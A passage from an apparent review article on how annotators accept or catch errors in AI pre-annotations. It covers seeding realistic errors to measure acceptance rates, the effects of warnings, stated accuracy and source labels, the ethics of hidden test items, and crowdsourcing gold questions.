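|---|---|---|
| Altered digits | 82% | 18% |
| Value from the wrong cell (another year or scope) | about 77% | about 23% |
| Value that breaks the reporting rules | 31% | 69% |

Annotators could catch the first two kinds by comparing the suggestion with the table. They could catch the third only if they understood the rules well enough to see that a number in a plausible place was the wrong one.

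Many of the annotators who accepted the rule errors had probably misread the rules themselves, rather than deferred to the AI because they were out of their depth. The evidence comes from another table in the experiment, for the phone maker BlackBerry, where the AI's suggestion was correct. To see this, annotators had to know that companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions in two ways, using either the average emissions of the local electricity grid or the emissions of the suppliers they have contracts with. 79% of annotators rejected the suggestion, whereas people who defer when they are unsure would have accepted it.

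Nobody in the experiment did the task without suggestions, a limitation that Beck and colleagues acknowledge, so excess acceptance is unknown for all three kinds of error. It is probably close to the full 18% for altered digits, since few people would enter the same wrong number on their own, and could be much smaller than 69% for rule errors.

The percentages also rest on very few tables. The researchers scored only the last seven of the ten, and four of those contained errors. Besides BlackBerry's, only the table for the airline JetBlue had markedly low accuracy, so the figure for rule errors may come from a single item. The suggestions were also wrong 40% of the time for half the annotators and 70% of the time for the other half. Errors are rarer in ordinary work, so all three acceptance rates may be higher there.

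### Effort, first impressions and pay

The researchers randomly varied three features of the task. The first was the effort required to reject a suggestion. Half of the annotators only had to mark a value as incorrect, and the other half also had to type the right one. Those who had to type rejected fewer suggestions, so they left more errors uncorrected but wrongly rejected fewer correct values.

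In the simple comparison, annotators who had to type corrections were slightly more accurate, at 68% against 66%, a statistically significant difference, but accuracy did not differ in a regression that also took account of demographics, attitudes to AI and time spent. The requirement seems to have made people more reluctant to reject suggestions, with little effect on how well they told right from wrong. The BlackBerry table may explain part of the small gain, because most people wrongly rejected its suggestion and any reluctance to reject would have improved accuracy there. A test that only asks annotators to tick "incorrect" will probably show a lower acceptance rate than everyday work, where annotators also have to enter the correction.

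The second feature, whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, made no meaningful difference to how people treated the next seven. Excluding annotators who gave the same answer on all ten tables did not change the result.

This is surprising, because Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that when people supervised a simulated system with an aid that identified faults, the aid's failures affected trust, complacency and automation bias more than its correct recommendations did. In the emissions task, an opening error could lower an annotator's trust only if the annotator noticed it. Both groups also later saw the same four errors in seven tables, so anyone who started with a good impression soon had reason to revise it. The emissions result is weak evidence about what happens when a long run of good suggestions precedes the first error.

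The third feature was a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 in pay, which half of the annotators could earn by being among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect, perhaps because it was too small or too hard to win. Money also cannot help someone who is already trying but does not understand the rules.

#### Attitudes to AI

Annotators' attitudes to AI and automation mattered more than any of the three features. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six survey questions about their views. Those with less favourable attitudes rejected more suggestions, so they changed more correct values, but they also caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues call these attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic traits.

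The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so some other trait of sceptical people may explain the difference. Scepticism also helped partly because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, which would not be true of a usable tool.

### Matching seeds to the machine's own errors

Because acceptance varies so much between kinds of error, a test can predict how many natural errors will get through only if the seeds resemble them. The expected acceptance rate is a weighted sum:

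expected acceptance rate = w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + w₃ × a₃ + …

Here each w is the share of the machine's natural errors that are of one kind, and the matching a is the acceptance rate for that kind. Suppose 20% of a model's errors are altered digits, 30% are values from the wrong cell and 50% break the reporting rules. With the rates from the emissions experiment:

0.20 × 18% + 0.30 × 23% + 0.50 × 69% = 3.6% + 6.9% + 34.5% = 45%

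An organiser who planted only digit errors would report an acceptance rate of 18% and think that annotators catch more than four in five of the model's mistakes, when they catch just over half. The organiser would also not know that 345 of every 450 errors left in the finished data are rule errors, because the test included none.

The mix of seeds does not have to match the natural mix exactly, because the organiser can apply the weights afterwards. But the estimate is less precise when some kinds of seed are rare. With 100 independent decisions on seeds, split 20, 30 and 50 like the natural errors, the 95% margin around the 45% estimate is about 8.5 points either way. If the 100 are instead 50 digit errors, 40 wrong-cell errors and only 10 rule errors, the margin is about 15 points. If there are no rule errors at all, weighting cannot make up for their absence.

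#### Finding out which errors the machine makes

The weights have to come from somewhere, and the obvious source is a record of past corrections, like the reasons that checkers logged for the emissions dataset. Such a record contains only the errors that people noticed. Suppose a reviewer checks the output of the model in the example and catches errors at the same rates as the crowdworkers:

| Kind of error | True share | Share of the errors caught |
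|---|---|---|
| Altered digits | 20% | 30% |
| Wrong cell | 30% | 42% |
| Rule error | 50% | 28% |

An organiser who used the right-hand column as weights would predict an acceptance rate of about 34% instead of 45%, because the errors that most easily deceive reviewers are the most likely to be missing from the record.

To catch errors, Beck, Steinberg and colleagues had two trained non-experts check each report separately. Of the 139 reports, 56 went on to experts because the two checkers had disagreed or asked for help, and the other 83 became reference data without expert review. But everyone could see GPT-4's values, and the team acknowledges that it is unclear how far this led people to confirm them. A safer way to estimate the weights is to have experts label a random sample without seeing the machine's output, then compare their labels with it.

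### Ways of making seeds

The simplest method is to alter correct labels by hand, as Rehbein and colleagues did, but people tend to invent errors that are easier to spot than a machine's. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) gives an example from a test for AI reviewers of scientific papers. The test used ten psychology papers, each with ten planted errors drawn from a list of 62 types. The first version was useless because AI models caught the errors too easily. Making subtler errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, so that a reviewer had to notice missing information.

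A second method is to suggest the label the model ranked second. Many classifiers give every possible label a probability. If a model rates "Jordan" as 70% likely to be a place and 28% likely to be a person, the organiser can show "person" as the suggestion. The error then fits the particular item and is close to one the model would have made. But when the top label has a probability of 99.9%, the second may be absurd, so the organiser should use only items whose second label has a substantial probability. Some of these items will be ambiguous, so someone has to confirm that the second label is wrong.

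Organisers can also sample from the model's past errors. Suppose a model has mislabelled 100 place names, 60 as organisations, 35 as people and five as something else. The organiser picks new place names and gives them wrong labels in the same proportions. This reproduces the overall mix of errors but ignores the individual word. A model might often label "Brussels" an organisation, because journalists use the word to mean the European Union, and "Jordan" a person. Random sampling would sometimes swap these labels and produce errors that are less believable than the model's own. Using only labels to which the model also gives a high probability for that item would reduce the problem. In crowdsourcing, organisers can copy workers' common mistakes in the same way.

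Finally, a language model can write the errors. This is quick and suits tasks where the suggestion is a sentence instead of a label, but the results may look artificial. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a language model to insert contradictions into scientific papers and asked people to rate 50 of them for naturalness. The raters gave lower marks for the flow between sentences. All of the AI review systems in the study did worse on real mistakes than on the inserted ones, so their performance on inserted errors overstated how well they catch real ones. People may not react to artificial errors as AI systems do, but an awkward sentence could alert them too.

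Whatever the method, it helps to grade seeds by how obvious they are and report the results for each grade, because a single average can hide how detection varies with difficulty. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) did this for errors planted in astrophysics and machine learning papers. Most AI reviewers caught more blatant errors than subtle ones. The strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors, while the weakest missed most of the blatant ones.

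Very obvious seeds are useful for checking attention. In *Social Story Frames* (2025), annotators rated how likely various interpretations of a story were, including one that GPT-4o had deliberately made implausible. If an annotator called it likely, the researchers discarded all ten of that person's ratings for the story. This check removes people who click through without reading, and it may catch extreme trust in machines. However, someone who passes could still accept a wrong interpretation that sounds reasonable.

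#### Changing the item instead of the suggestion

An organiser can also keep the suggestion the same and change the item so that the suggestion becomes wrong. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Every teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. In one version, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion too harsh. In the other, one answer was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion too lenient. The researchers also checked that the errors resembled ones ChatGPT-4o made when grading the exercises.

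With this design, annotators cannot tell from the suggested mark alone which way it is wrong. The design works well for exercises, which an organiser can rewrite, but would be much harder to apply convincingly to an X-ray.

The items were easy, because teachers had a list of which answers were right and wrong. Even so, their final marks differed from the fair ones by an average of 1.4 to 1.9 points, depending on the version, compared with 3 points if they had left the suggested mark unchanged. No teacher graded this exercise without a suggested mark, so some of that difference may reflect ordinary variation in grading.

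The direction of the error affected how believable it was when it came from a machine. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and half that an AI had. When the mark was too harsh, the average difference from the fair mark was about 1.6 points with the AI label and 1.4 with the human label. Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased this difference by 22% after adjusting for teachers' characteristics, though the raw averages differ by only about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The teachers' answers suggest that they took harshness as a sign of competence, but they answered after grading and may have been justifying their marks. An organiser should therefore plant errors in both directions if the machine makes both.

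### When a suggestion is too far off

Psychologists have studied a simpler form of plausibility, the distance between a piece of advice and a person's own opinion. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked students to estimate the dates of historical events, showed them another person's estimate and let them revise their own. He measured how far they moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

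A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. If someone first dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905, sees advice of 1830 and settles on 1890, the weight is 15 ÷ 75, or 0.2.

In one experiment, a computer chose advice for 48 students from a pool of real answers. The advice was near, fairly far from or very far from each student's own answer. Yaniv divided the students into two groups by the accuracy of their first estimates. The table also shows roughly how many years they moved their estimates, calculated by multiplying the weight by the average distance.

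| Average distance of advice | Weight, more knowledgeable | Years moved | Weight, less knowledgeable | Years moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 years | 0.33 | 8 | 0.44 | 11 |
| 50 years | 0.27 | 14 | 0.53 | 27 |
| 94 years | 0.17 | 16 | 0.49 | 46 |

The more knowledgeable students weighted distant advice about half as much as near advice. The others showed no clear pattern, perhaps because they did not know enough to recognise a far-fetched date. This supports the idea that plausibility depends on what the annotator knows.

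Yaniv links the result to an older experiment by Bochner and Insko, in which people read a message recommending anywhere from eight hours of sleep a night down to none. As the recommendation became more extreme, readers moved a smaller share of the way towards it. Yaniv suggests that extreme messages make people look for counterarguments or think less of the source.

The way Yaniv generated the advice also mattered. In a further experiment with 76 students, a computer added or subtracted a fixed number of years from each student's first estimate. The less knowledgeable students gave very distant advice a weight of 0.30, compared with 0.49 when the advice came from real answers. The comparison is loose because different people took part and the distances were not identical, but it is another reason for caution about results from artificial errors. The students also gave more weight to advice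 that pointed towards the truth than to advice that pointed away from it, although nobody told them which was which. They evidently had some knowledge that their first estimates did not fully reflect.

A large error can still do harm when people give it less weight. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, ran six experiments with finer gradations of distance. People gave less weight to advice that was very far from their own estimate, and also to advice that was very near, often because they saw no need to change. The size of the change still grew with distance, as in the table above. Near advice also made people more confident in their answers, even when they did not change them. A wrong suggestion that agrees with an annotator's own mistake may therefore make the mistake harder to correct later.

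An acceptance rate can be misleading when annotations are numbers, such as marks or tumour percentages. Annotators may rarely leave a wildly wrong number unchanged but still correct it only part of the way. Organisers should therefore also record how far the final value is from the correct one, as Goulas and colleagues did.

These findings, like others from experiments that ask for a first answer, may not carry over fully to pre-annotation. *Advice as a form of social influence* reports five studies that compared asking for a first answer with showing the advice first. People who saw the advice first tended to push their estimates away from it, and fewer of them ended up close to it. A simple anchoring account would predict the opposite. Pre-annotation differs from both setups because an annotator who does nothing accepts the pre-filled label.

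#### Obvious errors as a warning

A seed that is too obvious can also affect how annotators treat later suggestions. In *Automation failures on tasks easily performed by operators undermine trust*, Madhavan and colleagues (2006) had people search for targets with an automated aid that made mistakes on either easy or difficult trials. Mistakes on the easy trials reduced trust in the aid more than mistakes on the difficult ones. People seem to assume that a machine that fails at a simple task can't be reliable at a harder one.

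Using only crude errors as seeds could therefore lower the acceptance rate, both because annotators catch those errors and because they then become warier of everything else. This wariness did not appear after the three opening errors in the emissions experiment, so it may depend on how glaring the errors are. An organiser can use both obvious and subtle seeds without this problem by giving them to different annotators or by placing the obvious ones at the end.

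## What annotators are told about the errors

Crude errors and the organiser's instructions can both make annotators wary. How much annotators know about the errors determines what their acceptance rate measures.

| What annotators know | What the acceptance rate measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing about errors | Habitual checking, unless they suspect a test |
| The tool sometimes makes mistakes | Habitual checking, if everyday work carries the same warning |
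| How accurate the tool is | Checking by people who know roughly how many errors to expect |
| Some errors are planted | Checking by people who expect a test |
| Which suggestions were wrong, after each one | How fast people learn to catch the errors |

Comparing two of these conditions can show why annotators accept errors. Suppose annotators who don't know about the seeded errors accept 40% of them, and a randomly chosen group who do know accept 15%. The first group could have caught many of the errors it missed, but wasn't checking closely enough. If the informed group instead accepts 38%, knowing about the seeded errors hardly helps. The annotators probably can't recognise the errors, and need clearer guidelines or more training.

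Even if annotators are told nothing, they may guess what the organiser is doing and change their usual behaviour. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, caution that their participants may have inferred that the experiment was about reliance and become more careful. If an organiser plants errors all year round and says so, annotators ordinarily work knowing they may be tested, so the acceptance rate correctly describes their behaviour under ordinary conditions. If annotators get feedback after every item, only the first seeded error shows how they check before they have learned anything about the tool's mistakes from that feedback.

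### Mild and forceful warnings

A short, general warning often has little effect. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) asked 186 medical students to choose between two diagnoses for each of three patients. The students then read an explanation, supposedly from ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. Half also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the notice and 15.3% without it.

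This is weaker evidence than it looks. The students rarely followed the advice even without the notice, so a warning could not have reduced their reliance much. The 95% interval also includes a halving of the odds of switching. Because the researchers wrote the cases to fit both diagnoses, a student who switched had not necessarily accepted an error.

Bo and colleagues found some benefit from reminding people to verify advice. They gave 400 crowdworkers difficult reasoning questions from a law school admission test, followed by right or wrong advice from GPT-4o. For some participants, the advice ended with the reminder. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

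| | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice | 56% | 44% |
| Switched to right advice | 66% | 71% |

The reminder seems to have helped people tell good advice from bad, though each percentage comes from roughly 100 decisions or fewer. It did not help them do this on a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar. There, the share of people who fully adopted a worse estimate fell from 32% to 21%, but the share who fully adopted a better one also fell, from 47% to 39%. Although the second drop was not statistically significant, the pattern looks more like general distrust than better judgement.

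*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people handle AI errors and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising, although few studies have tried it. In the emissions task, for example, a warning to check carefully would not help someone who had misread the reporting rules, but a warning about the particular rule might. An organiser who gives specific warnings should also plant errors that the warnings don't mention, or the test will only show how well people follow the warnings.

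#### Three experiments with marked mammograms

Three experiments at the University of Warwick, published in 2023, tested how forceful a warning has to be. Each split 40 participants, none of them clinicians, into two groups of 20. Participants searched mammograms for growths that the researchers had pasted in, aided by red boxes like the marks of a CAD program. Of the images with a growth, 60% had a box around it, 20% had a box in the wrong place, and the remaining 20% had no box. A quarter of the images without a growth had a box.

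In the first experiment, one group read that the boxes greatly helped people find cancers. The other group read that the boxes were "likely to cause you to miss a cancer" if used incorrectly. Each group saw its message in bold red type, followed by a reminder. For the second experiment, the researchers made both messages stronger. They asked one group to use the boxes and told the other to ignore them, saying that the boxes are often incorrect and that people rely on them too much. The third experiment repeated these messages but reduced the share of images with a cancer from 50% to 10%.

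The table shows how people who received the warning compared with people who received the praise, on images where the box was wrong.

| Experiment | Missed growths | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mild warning | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Forceful warning | Fewer, by 0.69 standard deviations | Fewer, by 0.72 standard deviations |
| Forceful warning, cancers rarer | No significant difference | Fewer, by 0.96 standard deviations |

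The forceful warning did not make people miss more cancers when the box was right. It also did not remove the boxes' influence, because even people told to ignore them made more mistakes when the boxes were wrong. The researchers suggest that a bright red box attracts attention whether or not people want to look. If so, a warning may work better against a label that annotators read and consider than against a mark that draws their eyes.

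These results are fairly weak evidence about warnings. The researchers calculated that the differences in misses and false alarms in the second experiment were only about twice as likely if the message mattered as if it did not. The reduction in false alarms when cancers were rare was better supported, at nearly nine to one. But no group received neutral instructions, so some of the difference may come from praising the boxes and asking people to use them. The forceful message also combined a warning with an order to ignore the boxes, an order that an organiser could hardly give to annotators whose job is to correct a machine's suggestions.

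### Stating the tool's accuracy

Telling annotators how accurate the suggestions are gives them more definite information than a warning does. The best way to test the effect is to keep the suggestions the same and vary only whether people know their accuracy, as Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) did in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. Participants read transcripts of a 1950s television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person, and tried to pick the one telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The guesses came from GPT-4, but the researchers chose transcripts so that it was right on one, two or three out of five.

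When participants did not know that the worst adviser was only 20% accurate, its advice lowered their scores significantly below what they had achieved alone. The drop disappeared when they knew. The best adviser, which was 60% accurate, improved their scores by about the same amount whether or not they knew its accuracy. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the difference to people having assumed that the AI was better than the weaker advisers were. Telling annotators the accuracy may therefore change little when it matches what they already believe.

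Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked people to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were truthful. A fictitious AI lie detector gave a verdict on each account. People followed the verdicts more when the detector's stated accuracy was 89% than when it was 54%. The detector's actual accuracy changed along with the stated figure, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of stated accuracy. However, untrained people are barely better than chance at detecting lies, so they would have had trouble noticing how often the verdicts were right.

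Annotators also have to take in the stated figure. Loconte and colleagues excluded 52 people who could not recall it afterwards, about one in eight of those who had passed an earlier attention check. Excluding them makes sense in an experiment on the effect of knowing the figure, but an organiser who wants to measure the effect of announcing it should keep them in.

If an organiser truthfully tells annotators that a tool is right 95% of the time, and then seeds errors into 10% of items, that figure overstates the accuracy of the suggestions they see. The figure may also raise the acceptance rate, since annotators reject suggestions less readily when they believe errors are rare. An organiser who wants to measure ordinary behaviour has a reason to keep the figure, but would then be telling annotators something false rather than just not mentioning the seeded errors.

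### Labelling the same advice as human or AI

Organisers can also vary who annotators think made the suggestion. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had written all the advice, and two of the eight diagnoses were wrong. Half of the physicians read that the advice came from an AI called CHEST-AI, and the other half read that it came from an experienced radiologist. Both sources were described as having a performance record equal to that of experts in the field.

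| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 42% |
| Accepted one | 44% | 41% |
| Rejected both | 28% | 17% |
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 62% |

The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but that belief did not significantly affect the accuracy of their diagnoses. Asking annotators what they think of a tool is therefore a poor substitute for counting the errors they accept. The experiment had no unaided group, so we don't know how many of the same errors the radiologists would have made without the advice.

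A more recent experiment found a similarly small effect. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, had 46 people without medical training check X-rays for broken bones. The advice they received was labelled "AI" in one half of the session and "Other participants" in the other, and about a third of it was wrong. People accepted 26% of the wrong advice, with no reliable difference between the labels, but took about 90 milliseconds longer to respond when the label was "AI". A second experiment replaced "Other participants" with "Radiologists". In that experiment, people accepted 92% of the correct advice about unbroken bones when it was labelled "Radiologists" and 88% when it was labelled "AI".

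The researchers conclude that people are a little more cautious with an AI's advice. A delay of 90 milliseconds could matter in a theory of how people decide, but is unlikely to change a dataset's quality. The Greek teachers who graded exercises followed harsh marks more closely when they thought the marks came from an AI. The stated source of a suggestion therefore matters sometimes, but the kind of error usually matters more.

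Showing one person both labels also draws attention to the comparison. A later experiment with the CHEST-AI label, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, showed each physician only one label. The researchers worried that people who saw both would adjust their ratings to fit their attitudes to AI.

### When a warning wears off

A low acceptance rate soon after a warning may not last. In the second Warwick experiment, people spent less than two seconds on a typical image, so they would have finished all 200 within about ten minutes of reading the message. A working annotator may label thousands of items in the days after reading a warning.

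Annotators may stop noticing a message they see every day. Bo and colleagues compare this to alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore repeated alarms. They expect disclaimers to work best for new users and in short sessions. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a small survey experiment on AI disclaimers, lists this habituation among the questions researchers still need to test.

Experience with a good tool also contradicts the warning. According to *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022), telling people that a system is accurate increases their reliance on it, but seeing it make correct recommendations increases it more. If the same holds for warnings, a few hundred correct suggestions could outweigh a sentence about possible mistakes. The third Warwick experiment avoided this problem because only 60 of its 305 boxes marked a cancer, so participants kept seeing boxes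 that confirmed the warning. That may be why the warning still reduced false alarms over 1,000 images.

Seeded errors can also prolong the effect of a warning, since each one an annotator catches reminds them that the tool makes mistakes. The effect may therefore last longer in a test with many seeded errors than in ordinary work.

To find out whether a warning fades, an organiser needs a warned group and an unwarned group, chosen at random, with the same low rate of seeding over several weeks. The results might look like this:

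| Acceptance rate | First week | Eighth week |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 40% | 40% |
| Warning | 25% | 35% |

Here the effect of the warning has shrunk from 15 percentage points to 5. Without the unwarned group, the organiser could not tell whether the warning's effect had worn off or whether everyone had become more tired or more trusting. About 150 independent decisions per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point effect in the first week. Detecting that it had shrunk to 5 points would take about 700 decisions per group in each period, or seven seeds per person with 100 people in each group.

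The organiser could then repeat the warning to a random half of the warned group. If that half's acceptance rate drops again, they had probably forgotten the warning or stopped noticing it. If the rate stays at 35%, they may no longer believe the warning, and further reminders will not help much.

### Whether it is fair to hide the errors

The argument for hiding seeded errors is that the test should show how annotators treat wrong suggestions in ordinary work, when they don't know which suggestions are wrong or that anyone is counting the ones they miss. Annotators who know about the test may check more carefully than usual, which would make the acceptance rate for seeded errors too low. The organiser therefore has to hide something, as Alberdi and colleagues hid the CAD program's high failure rate from the readers in their study.

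The argument against planting errors without telling annotators is that it misleads people who have done nothing wrong. They have been told to use the tool, often to save time, and can reasonably trust one that is usually right. If the organiser then cuts their pay or dismisses them for accepting planted errors, they suffer for following instructions.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) shows what such a penalty could cost. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, and some automatically saw AI advice that was usually wrong. In one condition, they gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and could decline to answer at no cost. Those who saw the advice were right 14% of the time and declined only 7% of the time, so they lost about 40 cents on average. That loss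 is trivial in an experiment, but losses under the same rule would matter if they came out of someone's wages.

The case for secrecy also depends on disclosure changing behaviour, and the evidence for this is mixed. A forceful warning can reduce acceptance of suggestions, but mild ones often have very little effect. An organiser may therefore be able to tell annotators that some suggestions are deliberately wrong, without saying when or how many, and still get a reasonable measure of habitual checking. But a notice that errors are planted could have a stronger effect than a warning that the tool makes mistakes, because it implies that someone is watching. The organiser can test this by giving the notice to a random half of the annotators.

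#### Consent, debriefing and penalties

The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception in research only if the study's value justifies it and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. The code also requires researchers to explain the deception to participants as early as they can and to let them withdraw their data. The US federal rules on research with human participants, 45 CFR 46, exempt some low-risk behavioural experiments from full ethical review. When such an experiment deceives participants about its nature or purpose, the exemption applies only if they agreed beforehand to be unaware or misled.

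Gaube and colleagues followed the psychologists' code, and their university exempted the study from full review under the federal rules. The physicians gave informed consent, knew that participation was voluntary, and could leave at any time. The published procedure ends with a short survey and does not include telling the physicians that CHEST-AI was invented, though the researchers may have done so afterwards. Companies that test annotators only for internal quality control may fall outside these rules, but their annotators have the same reasons to object.

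Consent in general terms is the easiest safeguard to combine with a useful measurement. Before starting, annotators agree to work with suggestions, some of which may be deliberately wrong, but do not learn which. This respects them more than saying nothing, but people who need the work may not feel free to refuse. Annotators who agreed months ago and have forgotten will behave more naturally, but their consent means less.

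Debriefing annotators lets the organiser correct any false beliefs the test has created. Someone who accepted a planted error may have taken it as an example of how to apply the rules, and repeated the mistake on later items. The organiser should show annotators the planted errors and correct any that remain in the data. But people who know about one test will expect another, and may tell their colleagues. An organiser who wants to repeat the measurement can wait until the end of data collection to debrief everyone, or use new annotators each time.

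A cover story needs more justification than saying nothing about the errors, because it adds a false statement. Van Maanen and colleagues advertised their experiment as a data-labelling job to validate AI. They did not ask participants whether they believed this, but in similar studies up to 95% of participants believed the cover story. An organiser testing a real tool on real work seldom needs a cover story, because leaving the seeds unmarked is enough.

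Promising not to penalise individuals answers the most serious objection, since annotators then lose nothing by trusting the tool. An organiser who only wants to know whether pre-annotation is safe for a project can easily make this promise, because the group's acceptance rate is enough. The organiser can also remove names before analysing the results, so that nobody can use the results against an annotator later. An organiser who plants errors to find out which annotators are careless cannot use this safeguard.

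## Seeded errors as quality control in paid annotation

Companies that employ paid annotators plant test items mainly to catch careless workers. Some of these items are seeded errors, so the companies also collect acceptance rates, though they often don't call them that. Workers whose pay depends on the tests have a reason to learn to spot them, and spotting one can change how they treat later items.

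### Turning workers' mistakes into test items

Writing gold questions by hand is slow, and a large job needs many of them because workers remember the ones they have seen. CrowdFlower, a company that divided large jobs into small online tasks, automated the writing and called the result programmatic gold. *Evaluating a Worker in Performing Crowd Sourced Tasks and Providing In-Task Training*, a patent application by Oleson, Sorokin and colleagues (2013), describes how it worked for business listings. Workers saw a business's name, address and phone number with a link to a website, and had to say whether the website belonged to that business.

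The software picks listings on which workers have already agreed and treats their shared answer as correct. It then alters each listing to make that answer wrong. For example, if it changes Gramercy Tavern's city from New York to Albany but the link still leads to the New York restaurant, the worker should answer "no". Unlike an ordinary gold question, the altered listing shows the worker a plausible match that the organiser knows to be wrong.

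The alterations copy mistakes that workers often make. Some workers had accepted the website of Enterprise Lawyers, in Durango, Colorado, as that of Enterprise Group, a different business in the town. To target this mistake, the software rearranged parts of business names, so that Nulook Party became Automated Party. Oleson and colleagues wanted altered items to break the task's rules while looking like the original data. The Nulook example meets the first aim better than the second, because "Nulook" and "Automated" are much easier to tell apart than two companies called Enterprise.

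The software records which mistake each seeded error imitates, so it can also explain the error to workers who miss it. Workers who miss the Albany error see an explanation that the website is for a restaurant in New York, with a reminder to check the city and state.

#### Problems with agreed answers and uneven testing

Items that workers agree on tend to be easy, so a gold set built from them contains too few hard ones. Workers can also agree on a wrong answer. To address this, CrowdFlower let workers contest test items and withdrew any item that too many of them contested.

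Agreement is even weaker evidence that a label is correct when annotators start from a machine's labels, because they may all have kept the same error. Gold questions for pre-annotated work should therefore use labels from people who saw no suggestion.

CrowdFlower also gave fewer tests to workers who did well on them. This saves money but distorts the rate at which a group accepts seeded errors. Suppose two annotators each label half of a dataset, and one accepts 10% of seeded errors while the other accepts 50%. The average for the dataset is 30%. If the careful annotator sees 10 seeds and the careless one sees 50, they accept 1 and 25, and the pooled rate is 26 out of 60, or 43%. The organiser should calculate a rate for each person and weight it by how much ordinary work that person did.

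#### What the company's experiments tested

In one experiment, CrowdFlower ran a job of 9,659 business listings three times, once without gold questions, once with handwritten ones and once with automatically generated ones. Workers had to check each business's name against its website and correct it if necessary. The automatic questions were agreed answers that the software had not altered, so the experiment did not test the planted errors. In a second experiment, workers checked web addresses in a job drawn from 500,000 listings. It started with ten test items and scaled up from there.

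Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues write in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* that the company's work shows that automatic generation allows more gold questions and high-quality data at no extra cost. In the first experiment, the company estimated accuracy by checking 100 listings from each run, which was only enough to detect large differences in quality. If 90 of the 100 are correct, the 95% interval runs from 83% to 94%.

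### Nonsense phrases that the AI left unmarked

Professional annotators have faced a different kind of seeded error, in which the machine appears to miss an obvious mistake. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) planted such errors while testing a faster way to judge translations, using material from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which ranks translation systems every year. Annotators mark each error in a translation as minor or major, then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. In the new method, GPT-4 marks errors first, and the annotators delete, change or add marks before giving a score.

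The researchers hired 21 professional translators, all native German speakers, to judge translations from English. Twelve translation systems and a human translator had each translated the same 207 short passages. With GPT-4's help, annotators finished with 1.6 marked errors per passage, compared with about 0.5 without it, and took 52 seconds instead of 58.

The researchers used 12 attention checks for every 100 passages. In each, they corrupted part of a translation and made sure the AI did not mark that part. In their example, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" became "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". The AI still marked a real error, the word "He", which should have been "They". Annotators also judged the uncorrupted version at another point in the session, so the researchers could compare the two judgments.

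| | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the corrupted phrase | 56% | 71% |
| Marked more errors in the corrupted version | 54% | 61% |
| Gave the corrupted version a lower score | 86% | 76% |
| Average score, original version | 79.5 | 75.8 |
| Average score, corrupted version | 52.6 | 52.6 |

Annotators with AI failed to mark 29% of the corrupted phrases, while annotators without it failed to mark 44%. The rate was 15 percentage points lower with AI, so the AI's leaving phrases unmarked seems to have done no harm. In the mammography experiments, however, readers missed more cancers when the software left them unmarked.

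Annotators with AI did worse when judged by scores, giving the corrupted version a lower score 76% of the time, against 86% for annotators without AI. Those without AI marked the phrase only 56% of the time, so many of them had probably noticed the nonsense and lowered the score without marking it. People who were already editing the AI's marks may simply have been more inclined to add one. Zouhar and colleagues report an overall pass rate of 69% with AI and 65% without. This matches the average of the first three rows, but it doesn't show that annotators with AI did better in some of those rows and worse in others.

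The phrases were also very easy to spot. An annotator could tell without reading the source text that "squirrels are never" makes no sense in a sentence about a meeting. A fluent mistranslation, such as "cancelled" for "postponed", would be a much harder test. The results show that most of these annotators were reading the translations, but give little indication of how many ordinary errors they missed.

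Zouhar and colleagues propose skipping passages in which GPT-4 marks no errors. They calculate that this would save up to 24% of the budget while barely changing the ranking of the systems. Annotators added no marks to nearly 90% of these passages, which the researchers take as a sign that GPT-4 overlooks few errors. But the same annotators left 29% of the nonsense phrases unmarked when the AI had not marked them, so an absence of added marks is weak evidence that a passage has no errors.

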